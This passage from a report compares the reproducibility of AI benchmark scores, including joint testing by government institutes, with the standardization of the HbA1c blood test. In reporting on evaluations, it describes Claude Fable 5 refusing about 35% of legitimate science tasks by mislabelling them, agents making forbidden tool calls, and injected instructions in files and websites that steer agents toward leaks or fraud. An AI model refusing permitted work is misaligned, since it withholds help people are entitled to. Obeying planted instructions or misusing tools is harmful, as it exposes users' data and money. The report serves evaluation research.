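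Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two projects' rules give different success rates, costs or running times. Some do not concern failed runs, such as the gap in LLaMA's MMLU scores described earlier and a $14.41 cost difference that comes from comparing different parts of a coding benchmark. One case matters for budgets because two ways of counting reused text in requests to Anthropic's models differ by a factor of two. Laboratories that set the same token limit could therefore stop their agents at quite different points.

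To measure the effect of the grading rules alone, Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs. On tau-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places depending on the grader. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, the success rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. This 20.9-point gap matches the largest they report. The two rates arguably measure different things, since winning a medal is a different achievement from merely passing, but a table with a single "success" column would not show that difference.

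One proposal is for evaluators to publish a rollout card with each score. The card contains the full record of every attempt, including failures, and the rule used to compute the score from these records. It also lists what that rule leaves out. The file format from *Every Eval Ever*, described earlier, can hold prompts, outputs and marks. A rollout card also includes the agent's actions and the changes in its environment.

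Such records can be valuable for safety. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed the published records of GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely, and found that 20.6% of the responses GAP had certified as safe included forbidden tool calls. Readers could not have found this from the scores alone. However, a rollout card can't show what the agent would have done with more time or better tools.

Refusals raise the same question as crashes. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It labeled science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. The switch appeared only in a separate log entry. The evaluators compared Fable with other models both on the tasks it did alone and on those where Opus helped.

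Suppose Fable solved 60% of the tasks it did alone. Counting the other 35% of tasks as failures would give a score of 39%, and leaving them out would give 60% on a set with fewer science questions. The 39% measures what a customer would get from Fable without the fallback model. The 60% better reflects what Fable can do, but it leaves out some of the subjects that matter most for dangerous capabilities.

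Counting crashed runs as zero makes a model look safer in a test of dangerous capabilities. The same rule is cautious when a developer wants to advertise a capable model, because it lowers the model's score.

### A fixed setup or the best one for each model

Supporters of a fixed setup want to be able to attribute differences in scores to the models. ARC Prize adds that a true AGI should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface, without special help. A custom scaffold can contain a lot of its designers' thinking. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. With this scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of two Claude models scored 98.98%. These scores are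 weak evidence of which model is better at working out how to approach an unfamiliar game, because people had worked out much of the approach in advance.

Unequal effort also makes scores hard to compare. A large company can spend months adapting a scaffold to its own model, while an open model from a small laboratory may get only an afternoon of this work. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. An evaluator who tries many setups and keeps the best score will report one that is too high, even if the setups are equally good. With 20 such setups and a standard error of 3 points on each score, the best score will on average be 5.6 points above the true value.

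Zeng and colleagues' result has a bias of this kind. They reran every game on which the model scored below 80, with a higher effort setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept the higher of the two scores. If a model is equally likely to score 0 or 100 on a game, its average would be 50 after one run but 75 under this rule.

The case for using the best setup is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A high score shows that a model can do something, but a low score may only show that the evaluator's setup was poor. People who want to misuse a model will not limit themselves to a minimal interface. With its weights unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness, 38.3% under OpenAI's settings and 95.35% under Zeng and colleagues' scaffold. If these had been tests of hacking ability, an evaluator who relied on the 13.3% would have greatly underestimated what the model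 could help someone do.

The 95.35% is self-reported, and Zeng and colleagues could study the public games while they built the scaffold. The makers of Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, report a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from its official 30.16% to 99.95%. The official score comes from the semi-private games, and the 99.95% may come from a different set. Still, the conclusion would change only if the reruns and the choice of games explained an implausibly large part of these gains.

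A minimal setup also isn't neutral, because someone has to decide what to leave out. Discarding private reasoning hurts a model most if its developer trained it to depend on that reasoning. This would explain why the adapter helps some models much more than others, though the differences could also reflect how well each model writes notes.

The draft guidance from NIST aims for both comparability and performance optimization, and the Princeton comment lists both among its principles for designing an evaluation. Epoch AI suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do.

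ARC Prize now intends to publish both kinds of score, which is clearly better than publishing one. Readers can compare models within a column, and the difference between the columns shows how much each model depends on its company's memory features. But an evaluator has to pay for two sets of runs, and scores are sometimes published without their labels, as the unlabeled column shows.

A deeper problem is that the search for the best setup has no clear stopping point. The Provider Adapter is an improved setup, but it may not be the strongest. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help.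 For an evaluator worried about misuse, the joint performance is what matters, because attackers can also let the model run code.

Suppose a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol would have avoided them on both the fixed setup (13.3%) and its developer's recommended settings (38.3%). Even with both scores, the regulator would need to know how many setups the evaluators had tried, how much they had spent and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. Government institutes have begun raising token limits and adding tools to see whether scores keep rising. If the score is still rising, the best result so far is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the regulator should leave a margin below the threshold.

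## Government institutes testing the same model, and the common procedures that followed

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, on the same benchmarks and met weekly to compare results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published this pilot as a first attempt at joint testing. The institutes wanted to practice testing together, not to learn anything new about Llama, so they used old benchmarks that strong models had nearly mastered.

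### A bug and a choice

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight, but the model scored 96.4% in the US test and 89.9% in Singapore's. It scored 94.8% in the UK's.

The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed the model different numbers of tokens for its reasoning. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, a difference of about 83 correct answers on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. If Singapore had worked alone, it would probably have published the lower score.

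A small gap remained between the UK and the US. Their reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points match the standard errors for 1,319 problems. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points

The 1.6-point gap is then of borderline statistical significance. But both teams used the same problems, so the choice of problems can't have contributed to the gap, and the true random error is smaller than this calculation implies. A real difference of about a point probably remained, perhaps because the UK team used different worked examples.

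The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, gives the model a passage and a question, and some of the questions have no answer in the passage. Here the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much it mattered:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0 | yes | detailed, tuned to this test | 82.7 |
| Singapore | 4 | no | basic | 77.5 |
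| UK | 0 | no | basic | 73.3 |

The F1 score on this test measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Denmark" and the model writes "They came from Denmark". It has included the whole reference (recall of 1), but only a quarter of its words belong there (precision of 0.25), so

F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

A prompt that asks for the shortest possible answer can raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension. The US and UK prompts differed in both reasoning and instructions, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the 9.4-point gap.

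The GSM8K scores differed because of an error in one team's software, although the teams meant to measure the same thing. The SQuAD2.0 scores differed without any error because the teams were measuring different things. The UK measured what the model does with a basic request, while the US came closer to measuring what it can do with a carefully written one. To report a single score, the institutes would have had to choose which of these to measure. Instead, they reported the range of scores across prompting strategies.

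Score gaps caused by bugs aren't always easy to tell apart from those caused by legitimate choices. A token limit that cuts off a correct solution is a bug if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do the math, but a legitimate choice if the evaluator wants to know what it can do with a fixed number of tokens.

Joint debugging can miss errors that all the teams share. The teams looked for errors because their scores disagreed. If all three had extracted answers with the same faulty pattern, they would have agreed on a score that was too low and had no reason to look further. Agreement reached through joint debugging is weaker evidence than agreement between laboratories that never talked to each other. The pilot led the institutes to discuss registering their methods before testing and agreeing in advance on how to report negative results.

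### Nine languages, graded by different institutes

The network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Applying a lesson from that exercise, the organizers of the next one left the grader models' verdicts off the sheet that human graders filled in, so that the verdicts would not influence them. The organizers also used two grader models instead of one.

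That third exercise, on agents, was the largest. The network published a summary in July 2025 and the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. Half of the exercise tested whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some requests were plainly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as sending information to a contact when two contacts have the same name.

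Singapore ran all the main tests, and institutes then graded the transcripts in the languages they knew. The pass rate varied by language from about 33% to 57% for Model A, a large commercial model, and from about 14% to 35% for Model B, a smaller open model.

These differences between languages are hard to interpret because the graders changed along with the language. Seah and colleagues report that some graders forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable" when, for example, a technical failure made a case impossible to judge. The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, including those that could not be judged. A team with 60 passes and 20 unjudgeable cases among 156 tasks would have a pass rate of 38% (60/156). Leaving out the unjudgeable cases would raise it to 44% (60/136).

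In the report, the Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French team gives it as 60%. The French team may have left out eight tasks, since 89 passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks and 60.1% of 148, but the difference could also be a simple error.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. On a malicious task, only an outright refusal passes. On a harmless but risky task, an agent fails if it cannot use its tools, just as it fails if it leaks a password, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. The Canadian team noticed the opposite problem in Farsi, where agents that started on a harmful task often finished only part of it because they could not use the translated tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it. The French team advises reading the pass rates separately for each type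 of task, because success means something different in each.

Two models also graded the transcripts. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that they disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The rates varied widely by language, from 15% to 36% for the first model and from 23% to 41% for the second, which officially supports only English.

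Both grader models were usually more lenient than people, though they were stricter for Mandarin. The overall human pass rate was about 35%, and the weaker grader disagreed with people in 28% of cases. If it had been more lenient in all of those cases, it would have reported a pass rate of 63%. The real shift was smaller because some errors went the other way, but a disagreement rate of 28% can make a score very misleading.

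Some disagreements were about whether a task was malicious. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the grader models classified the request as harmless. The French team pointed out that graders did not need to make this decision, because the organizers already knew which tasks were malicious. It wrote a grading prompt limited to the outcome and tried it in one complete run. Other disagreements came from partial compliance, as in the jailbreak tests described earlier. Agents sometimes began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, while some grader models passed it because the agent had not finished.

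### Which settings changed the agents' scores

In the other half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a file or program. The puzzles came from Cybench, which has 40 at a professional level, and Intercode, which has 79 that are mostly easier. The institutes agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running Python and system commands. They then changed one setting at a time.

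Most changes had little effect. In a statistical model of all the runs, rewording the agent's instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting.

Temperature affected one model's success rate, but the report is inconsistent about which model. In the detailed analysis, Model E's success rate fell as the temperature rose and Model F's did not. In the list of key findings and in UK AISI's summary, the models are reversed. The detailed analysis is almost certainly right because it includes the data, which show that Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest.

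The likely reason is that the institutes had not aligned the limits on which tokens each model could choose. Model F's software let it choose only from the 64 most probable tokens, and only from those that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had neither restriction, so a high temperature could lead it to pick very unlikely tokens. Both models ran at temperature 0.7, but Model E's output could be more random than Model F's at that setting.

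Repeated attempts at each puzzle were essential. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E was similarly inconsistent on 39. A laboratory that ran each puzzle once would have got an essentially random result on about half of them. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off.

The analysts estimated the effect of lower token limits by rescoring finished runs, counting a run as a success only if it had succeeded within the lower limit. Both models had nearly reached their best scores before 1 million tokens. Model E reached the 2.5 million limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit barely helped because the model kept repeating plans that had already failed. An evaluator therefore has to raise a limit to find out whether it is lowering the score, since the number of runs that reach it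 isn't enough to tell.

This result may not hold for stronger models. The network's best practice document, described below, cites work by UK AISI in which larger budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks.

Without the Python tool, the agents ran Python through the command line, and their success rates fell only slightly. On Intercode, however, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens and Model F about 120 times as many. Two laboratories with different tools could therefore report similar scores under a generous token limit but quite different scores under a tight one.

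The most serious problem was bugs in the test environment. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of such bugs in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's.

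That difference is large enough to affect the comparison between the models. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode puzzles and Model F 56.5%. Applying the bug rates to these scores gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

| Treatment of failed attempts with signs of a bug | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| Leave them out | 70.5% | 68.4% |
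| Count them as successes | 71.7% | 73.9% |

Model E's lead shrinks from 11 points to 2 and then disappears. The last row is an extreme case, since the agents would surely have failed some of these attempts anyway. A keyword search also flags timeouts caused by an agent's own slow code, and the scores come from runs at a slightly higher temperature than the runs searched for bugs. More capable models might have found ways around the bugs, and Model F gave up quickly. Still, the size of Model E's lead depends heavily on the rule for broken runs.

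### Compared with sending one sample to many laboratories

Chemists have a standard way to measure how much laboratories disagree. An organizer divides one well-mixed sample, sends a portion to each laboratory and collects all the results before any laboratory sees another's. Medical laboratories regularly take part in such comparisons, which are called external quality assessment.

The 2024 pilot comes closest to this. Three institutes measured the same model on the same items, and the published table includes both Singapore's first result and the corrected one. But the institutes discussed their work every week, so their results weren't independent. They may not have tested quite the same sample either, because the network lists model versions, compression and hosting among the choices that can change a result.

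Three laboratories are also too few to measure disagreement. The final GSM8K scores of 96.2%, 94.8% and 96.4% have a standard deviation of 0.9 points. With three results, the usual 95% interval for the true standard deviation between laboratories runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The pilot is therefore compatible with either excellent or poor agreement among institutes in general.

The third exercise involved more countries but was a different kind of study, which chemists would call a ruggedness test. In such a test, a laboratory deliberately changes the conditions of a procedure to see which ones it has to control. One institute did nearly all the runs in the tests of fraud and leaks. In the hacking tests, the institutes agreed on a baseline and divided the variations among themselves, and Seah and colleagues break the results down by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute. Chemists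 normally run a ruggedness test before an interlaboratory comparison, so it makes sense to do this kind of study first.

An actual comparison would not be difficult to organize. The organizer would fix the model, the items and the written procedure, and ask perhaps ten institutes to submit scores independently. The institutes could then debug together, and the organizer would publish the scores from before and after. The scores from before debugging would show how much an outsider should trust a score from a single institute.

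### Guidance on how to run a test

The network released its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It tells evaluators to start with small trial runs, read transcripts, keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader, and record the model version, the host and the exact code version. The three institutes needed these records to find the GSM8K bug.

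The document recommends splitting a benchmark when an evaluator intends to improve the prompt. The evaluator experiments freely on a handful of items, tunes the prompt on 70% to 80% of the rest, and reports a score only for the remaining 20% to 30%. This avoids the inflated best-of-many scores described earlier.

Splitting the questions makes the reported score less precise on a small benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the score would come from about 40 to 60 of the 198 questions. With 50 questions, the standard error for a model that scores 77% is about 6 points, twice that of the full set. Two laboratories that split the questions differently would also report scores on different questions. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more.

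Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, to catch a faulty server or a wrong chat template. This is sensible, but it has the same weakness as the joint debugging in the pilot. A laboratory that investigates only when its score differs from the developer's tends to reproduce the developer's score, including any mistakes in it.

The list of exclusions is long. The document does not cover:

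- building new evaluations, or interpreting the results
- agents
- red-team testing, including jailbreaks and automated tests of refusals
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task
- expert assessments and open-ended tests in the real world

Most of the safety tests discussed so far fall under one of these headings. The common guidance is most developed for tests of knowledge and skill, where disagreements were already smallest. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

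The network's document builds on NIST AI 800-2, the voluntary American draft guidance. NIST organized the guidance around choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and in July the network still cited the initial public draft. In its comment on the draft, the Princeton University group urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation, alongside accuracy.

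The NIST center that wrote the draft has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is now working on measuring uplift, one of the subjects the network left out, and NIST is taking comments on a draft on the subject until February 22, 2027.

### Rules for reporting and rules for running

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, is a standard for what developers disclose about their tests, rather than how they run them. It applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, and it starts with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions, and it includes a three-page template. A reader can use it to check whether a report contains enough detail to judge the test.

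The three institutes documented their prompts thoroughly, but their SQuAD2.0 scores still differed by up to 9.4 points. The documentation was valuable because it allowed them to explain the gap, but a regulator with a threshold of 80 would still have had one score above it and two below.

Much of the guidance on running tests has the same limit, because it tells evaluators how to make choices but leaves the choices to them. For example, the network asks evaluators to document and justify the temperature but does not set one. Two laboratories could follow its document and still repeat the SQuAD2.0 disagreement. A procedure in the chemist's sense would specify the prompt, the number of examples, the token limit and the rule for extracting answers, and a laboratory that changed any of them could no longer claim to have followed it. The baseline for the hacking puzzles came closer to this, though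 it left out the restrictions on token choice that made the two models respond differently to temperature.

Governments have not settled the rules for reporting either. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of a 2025 meeting, reports that members agree evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but have not agreed on how flexible report templates should be. The Canadian institute favors as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material from safety tests, such as questions on chemical and biological hazards or details of successful jailbreaks. Unless outsiders had protected access to the withheld items, the most important tests would be the hardest for them to repeat.

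### One laboratory that tests everyone's models

Alternatively, a single trusted laboratory can do all the measuring. NIST (2026) launched such a program in July, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Owners of unpublished data supply a data set and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring. It plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty. Developers never see the test data, so they cannot train on it.

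Participation is voluntary. The program started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analyzing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none of them tests whether a model is dangerous or refuses harmful requests. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks.

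Scores from one laboratory are comparable because everyone uses the same instrument. Testing at a single laboratory doesn't help a developer who needs to test a model every week during training, or a foreign regulator who wants to check the result independently, and it can't reveal a bias in NIST's own procedure. "Blind" also has a narrower meaning here than in chemistry, because the developer doesn't know the questions but the laboratory knows whose model it is testing.

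NIST is also the American metrology institute, responsible for national measurement standards. Its British counterpart, the National Physical Laboratory, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement. Such institutes maintain the references at the top of many traceability chains and have long experience estimating uncertainty and organizing comparisons between laboratories. But they can't supply a reference for AI safety until someone defines the quantity it should represent.

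Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organizations such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities". The article concerns the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, rather than the general-purpose models examined in most of the tests above. It does not specify who should define the methods or whether anyone has to use them.

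## Hemoglobin A1c: a medical test whose results were made comparable

Hemoglobin A1c is a blood test for diabetes. In 1994, clinical chemists defined exactly what it should measure, and they then linked the results of laboratories around the world to that definition. Theodorsson (2022), in *Historical developments*, says the whole effort took about 20 years.

Glucose slowly attaches to hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) test measures the share of hemoglobin with glucose attached, which shows how high a person's blood sugar has been. Red cells circulate for about 106 days, and the result reflects the last 30 to 60 days most strongly. A glucose test shows blood sugar at a single moment. Doctors use HbA1c to monitor diabetes treatment, and in 2011 the World Health Organization also recommended it for diagnosis, with a cutoff of 6.5%.

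*HbA1c method performance*, by English and Lenters-Westra, reports that before 1993 different laboratories' results had a coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 20%. If the average result for a blood sample was 7%, a CV of 20% means a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. About a third of laboratories would then have reported either less than 5.6%, which suggests a healthy person, or more than 8.4%, which suggests poorly controlled diabetes.

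Part of this spread arose because laboratories had different measurands. Some reported all hemoglobin with sugar attached, others reported a narrower group called HbA1, and others reported HbA1c, which is narrower still. Calibration could not have made their results agree until they all chose the same measurand.

### Matching the method of one clinical trial

The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), a nine-year American study completed in 1993, showed that patients with lower HbA1c had a lower risk of complications such as eye disease. Doctors could now aim for a specific HbA1c value, such as 7%, but only if their laboratory and the trial's would report the same value for the same blood sample.

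American chemists therefore took the trial's own method, Bio-Rex 70, as the reference. It separates types of hemoglobin by electric charge. The trial had switched to a faster instrument partway through, and its laboratory kept comparing that instrument with Bio-Rex 70 on blinded samples to make sure the scale had not moved. In 1996, a program now known as NGSP (originally the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program) began aligning other methods with the reference.

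NGSP asked manufacturers to adjust their own methods, using whatever materials suited them, and then checked the results on fresh patient blood. According to NGSP's *Background*, sending every laboratory the same calibrator had worked for some methods but failed for others, because the processed calibrators were not commutable, meaning that they did not behave like fresh blood in every method.

A central laboratory in this system maintains the trial's scale. In 2018 the system also had three backup laboratories and six secondary ones, which ran ten routine methods and worked directly with manufacturers. The central laboratory checked the secondary laboratories every month with ten frozen samples.

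NGSP made results agree without establishing how much HbA1c a sample contained. The Bio-Rex 70 method also counted other substances as HbA1c. Japan and Sweden ran separate programs based on methods that counted fewer of these substances. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* (Weykamp, John and colleagues, 2008) gives the results for the same blood on each scale: 7.00% in the United States, 6.64% in Japan and 6.12% in Sweden. Laboratories could therefore agree closely with others in their own country but differ by up to 0.88 percentage points from those in another.

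### A chemical definition, and lower numbers

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) defined HbA1c by its molecular structure, as hemoglobin with glucose stably attached to the amino acid valine at the start of the protein's beta chain. It then developed a reference procedure that detects only this form, and published it in 2002.

On the IFCC scale, the blood sample in the example contains 53 millimoles of HbA1c per mole of hemoglobin (mmol/mol), which is 5.3%. The American figure of 7.0% was 1.7 points higher, mostly because of the other substances. If laboratories had switched to the correct percentages, a patient whose doctor had advised staying below 7% might have thought a result of 5.3% was excellent. The IFCC avoided this by recommending mmol/mol in 2007, since people are unlikely to confuse 53 with 7. English and Lenters-Westra cite a study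 that found patients' blood sugar control did not change after the switch.

Both networks measured the same blood samples and fitted a line to the results. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives this "master equation":

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

A result of 53 mmol/mol converts to 4.848 + 2.152, or 7.0%. The diagnostic cutoff of 48 mmol/mol converts to 6.54%, which rounds to the familiar 6.5%.

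The gap between the scales shrinks from 1.9 percentage points at 30 mmol/mol to 1.3 at 100 mmol/mol, where the IFCC percentage is 10.0% and the NGSP result is 11.3%. A doctor therefore can't convert between them by adding a fixed amount.

The equation describes how two procedures related on particular samples, so it could stop holding if either procedure changed. Weykamp and colleagues tested it in 12 comparisons between 2001 and 2006. At 53 mmol/mol, the American result stayed between 6.96% and 7.05%, with no trend. The Japanese result fell by about 0.03 percentage points per year, a small but statistically significant drift that nobody would have noticed without repeated comparisons.

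The trial's results remained useful after the definition of HbA1c improved. Bio-Rex 70 was biased as a measure of HbA1c, but researchers had linked its numbers to patients' health over many years. The master equation lets doctors apply those findings to results from a more accurate procedure.

### From the definition to a patient's result

ISO 17511:2020, the international standard for traceability in medical laboratories, describes a chain in which procedures and materials alternate. A procedure assigns a value to a material, which then calibrates the next procedure. For HbA1c, the steps are:

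1. **Measurand.** The IFCC defines the molecule to be counted and the unit, mmol of HbA1c per mol of hemoglobin.
2. **Reference procedure.** Chemists use an enzyme to cut a fragment of six amino acids off the start of each beta chain. They separate the fragments with glucose from those without and measure both, using either mass spectrometry or capillary electrophoresis (which separates molecules in an electric field). To convert the signals into a ratio, they first run mixtures of pure HbA1c and pure glucose-free hemoglobin, weighed out in known proportions.
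3. **Reference material.** The pure mixtures are not commutable with routine methods, so the European Reference Laboratory for Glycohemoglobin makes a second material from patients' blood. It produces eight pools a year from at least ten donors. The IFCC network, which had 21 laboratories in 2018, measures the pools with the reference procedure and assigns their values.
4. **Manufacturer's calibrator.** A manufacturer measures the pools with its own method and uses the results to assign a value to the calibrator that it sells.
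5. **Routine procedure.** A hospital runs the calibrator on its analyzer, which adjusts its readings to match the assigned value.
6. **Patient result.** The analyzer measures the patient's blood and reports mmol/mol, a percentage from the master equation, or both.

The hospital depends on the manufacturer for step 4, which outsiders can't easily inspect. It never handles the pure mixtures or runs the reference procedure itself. English and Lenters-Westra report that some manufacturers check each new batch of calibrator against one of their own older batches instead of the IFCC's pools. Some makers of small bedside devices produce new batches so often that they can't use the pools every time. If each batch is compared only with another in-house batch, an error in the original passes into all the later ones.

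A hospital can also break the chain by adjusting its own results. Suppose its results are 3% higher than average in an outside survey, so it multiplies all future results by 0.97. The adjusted results may look better, but they no longer depend only on the manufacturer's calibrator, and the cause of the problem remains. English and Lenters-Westra tell laboratories never to do this and to contact the manufacturer instead.

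### How uncertainties combine

If the errors at the different steps of the chain are independent, their standard uncertainties (the equivalent of standard deviations) combine as the root of the sum of squares:

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

For samples between 50 and 70 mmol/mol, Weykamp and colleagues report an expanded uncertainty of 1.0 for values assigned by the whole network. "Expanded" means that they doubled the standard uncertainty to cover about 95% of cases, so the standard uncertainty is 0.5. Suppose that the manufacturer's calibrator adds 0.6 and the hospital's own measurement adds 1.0. (These two numbers are hypothetical.) The total is

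√(0.5² + 0.6² + 1.0²) = √1.61 ≈ 1.27 mmol/mol

Doubling this gives 2.5, so the hospital could report 53 ± 2.5 mmol/mol, or about 7.0 ± 0.2%.

The total is well below the simple sum of 2.1 because independent errors often partly cancel. Halving the largest uncertainty, the hospital's, would reduce the total from 1.27 to 0.93, while halving the reference value's uncertainty would reduce it only to 1.19.

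The same numbers are combined differently to estimate how far two hospitals will disagree. An error in the reference value shifts both hospitals' results equally, so it cancels when they are compared. If the hospitals use different manufacturers, the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.6² + 1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.65. If they share a batch of calibrator, the manufacturer's error also cancels, leaving 1.41. Two hospitals can therefore agree well because they share an error, which is one reason chemists want a reference from outside the group.

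The formula also shows why the IFCC uses a network. A single reference laboratory may have a CV of up to 3% for the values it assigns, which is too high when the strictest goal for routine laboratories is 2%. There were 14 reference laboratories at the time. If their errors are independent, averaging their values reduces the CV to 3%/√14, or 0.8%, close to the network's actual limit of 0.9%.

### When the procedure defines the quantity

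Chemists can purify HbA1c and weigh it, but this doesn't work for many other tests. Gamma-glutamyl transferase (GGT) is an enzyme whose level in the blood rises when something blocks the bile ducts. Laboratories measure how fast it drives a chemical reaction, in units per liter (U/L). The speed depends on the temperature, acidity and chemicals used, so a blood sample has no single GGT activity until someone specifies these conditions.

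The IFCC fixed the conditions for measuring GGT in a reference procedure. Zhang and Wang (2020) followed it in *Comparability of four clinical laboratory measurement methods for GGT*. They warmed 2 milliliters of reaction solution to 37 °C, added 0.25 milliliters of serum and waited three minutes. They then added 0.5 milliliters of a second solution to start the reaction, waited another minute, and recorded how quickly a yellow product formed over the next three minutes.

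A laboratory that worked at 30 °C would get a different number without making any mistake, because it would be measuring a different quantity. ISO 17511:2020 has a separate type of chain for quantities defined by their measurement procedure, with the reference procedure at the top instead of a pure reference material. The pass rate on an AI benchmark is arguably such a quantity too.

Laboratories can get different results for the same enzyme if they measure it with different reactions. In a Spanish survey, Ricós, Perich and colleagues (*Standardization in laboratory medicine*, 2018) had to exclude 30 results for lactate dehydrogenase because they were twice as high as the others. The laboratories that reported them had used pyruvate as the starting chemical, while the rest had used lactate, which makes the reaction run the other way.

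Agreeing on a reference procedure doesn't guarantee that routine analyzers will match it. Zhang and Wang tested four routine systems whose manufacturers all claimed traceability to the IFCC procedure. The table gives each system's error relative to the reference value:

| Reference value (U/L) | Siemens | Beckman | Roche | Hitachi/BioSino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174.9 | +1.4% | −1.8% | −2.3% | −6.9% |
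| 108.3 | +0.6% | −4.2% | −6.7% | −6.2% |
| 32.4 | −4.3% | −9.6% | −10.8% | −15.1% |

The systems agree fairly well on high values but poorly on low ones. Zhang and Wang used one analyzer of each type in Beijing, so the table is weak evidence of how the brands perform elsewhere. It does show that an analyzer can have an error of 15% even when its manufacturer claims traceability.

### What keeps the system working

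Chains deteriorate as materials run out, instruments change and staff leave, so several organizations keep checking them.

The IFCC network tests its own members twice a year with samples whose values they don't know. A laboratory that fails or doesn't submit results twice in a row loses its status. Of the 105 sets of results due in the period that Weykamp and colleagues reviewed, 95 passed, 5 failed and 5 never arrived. No laboratory missed twice in a row. Two laboratories had small, persistent biases in opposite directions, which largely cancel in the network's average.

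In every study, the network also measures the next batch of calibrators, and often a retired batch, alongside the current one. Chemists weigh the ingredients of each new mixture, so they can compare its expected value with the measured one. One of ten batches failed this check, with a difference of 3.6 mmol/mol when the limit was 1.2. Without the overlap, the faulty batch could have shifted results worldwide.

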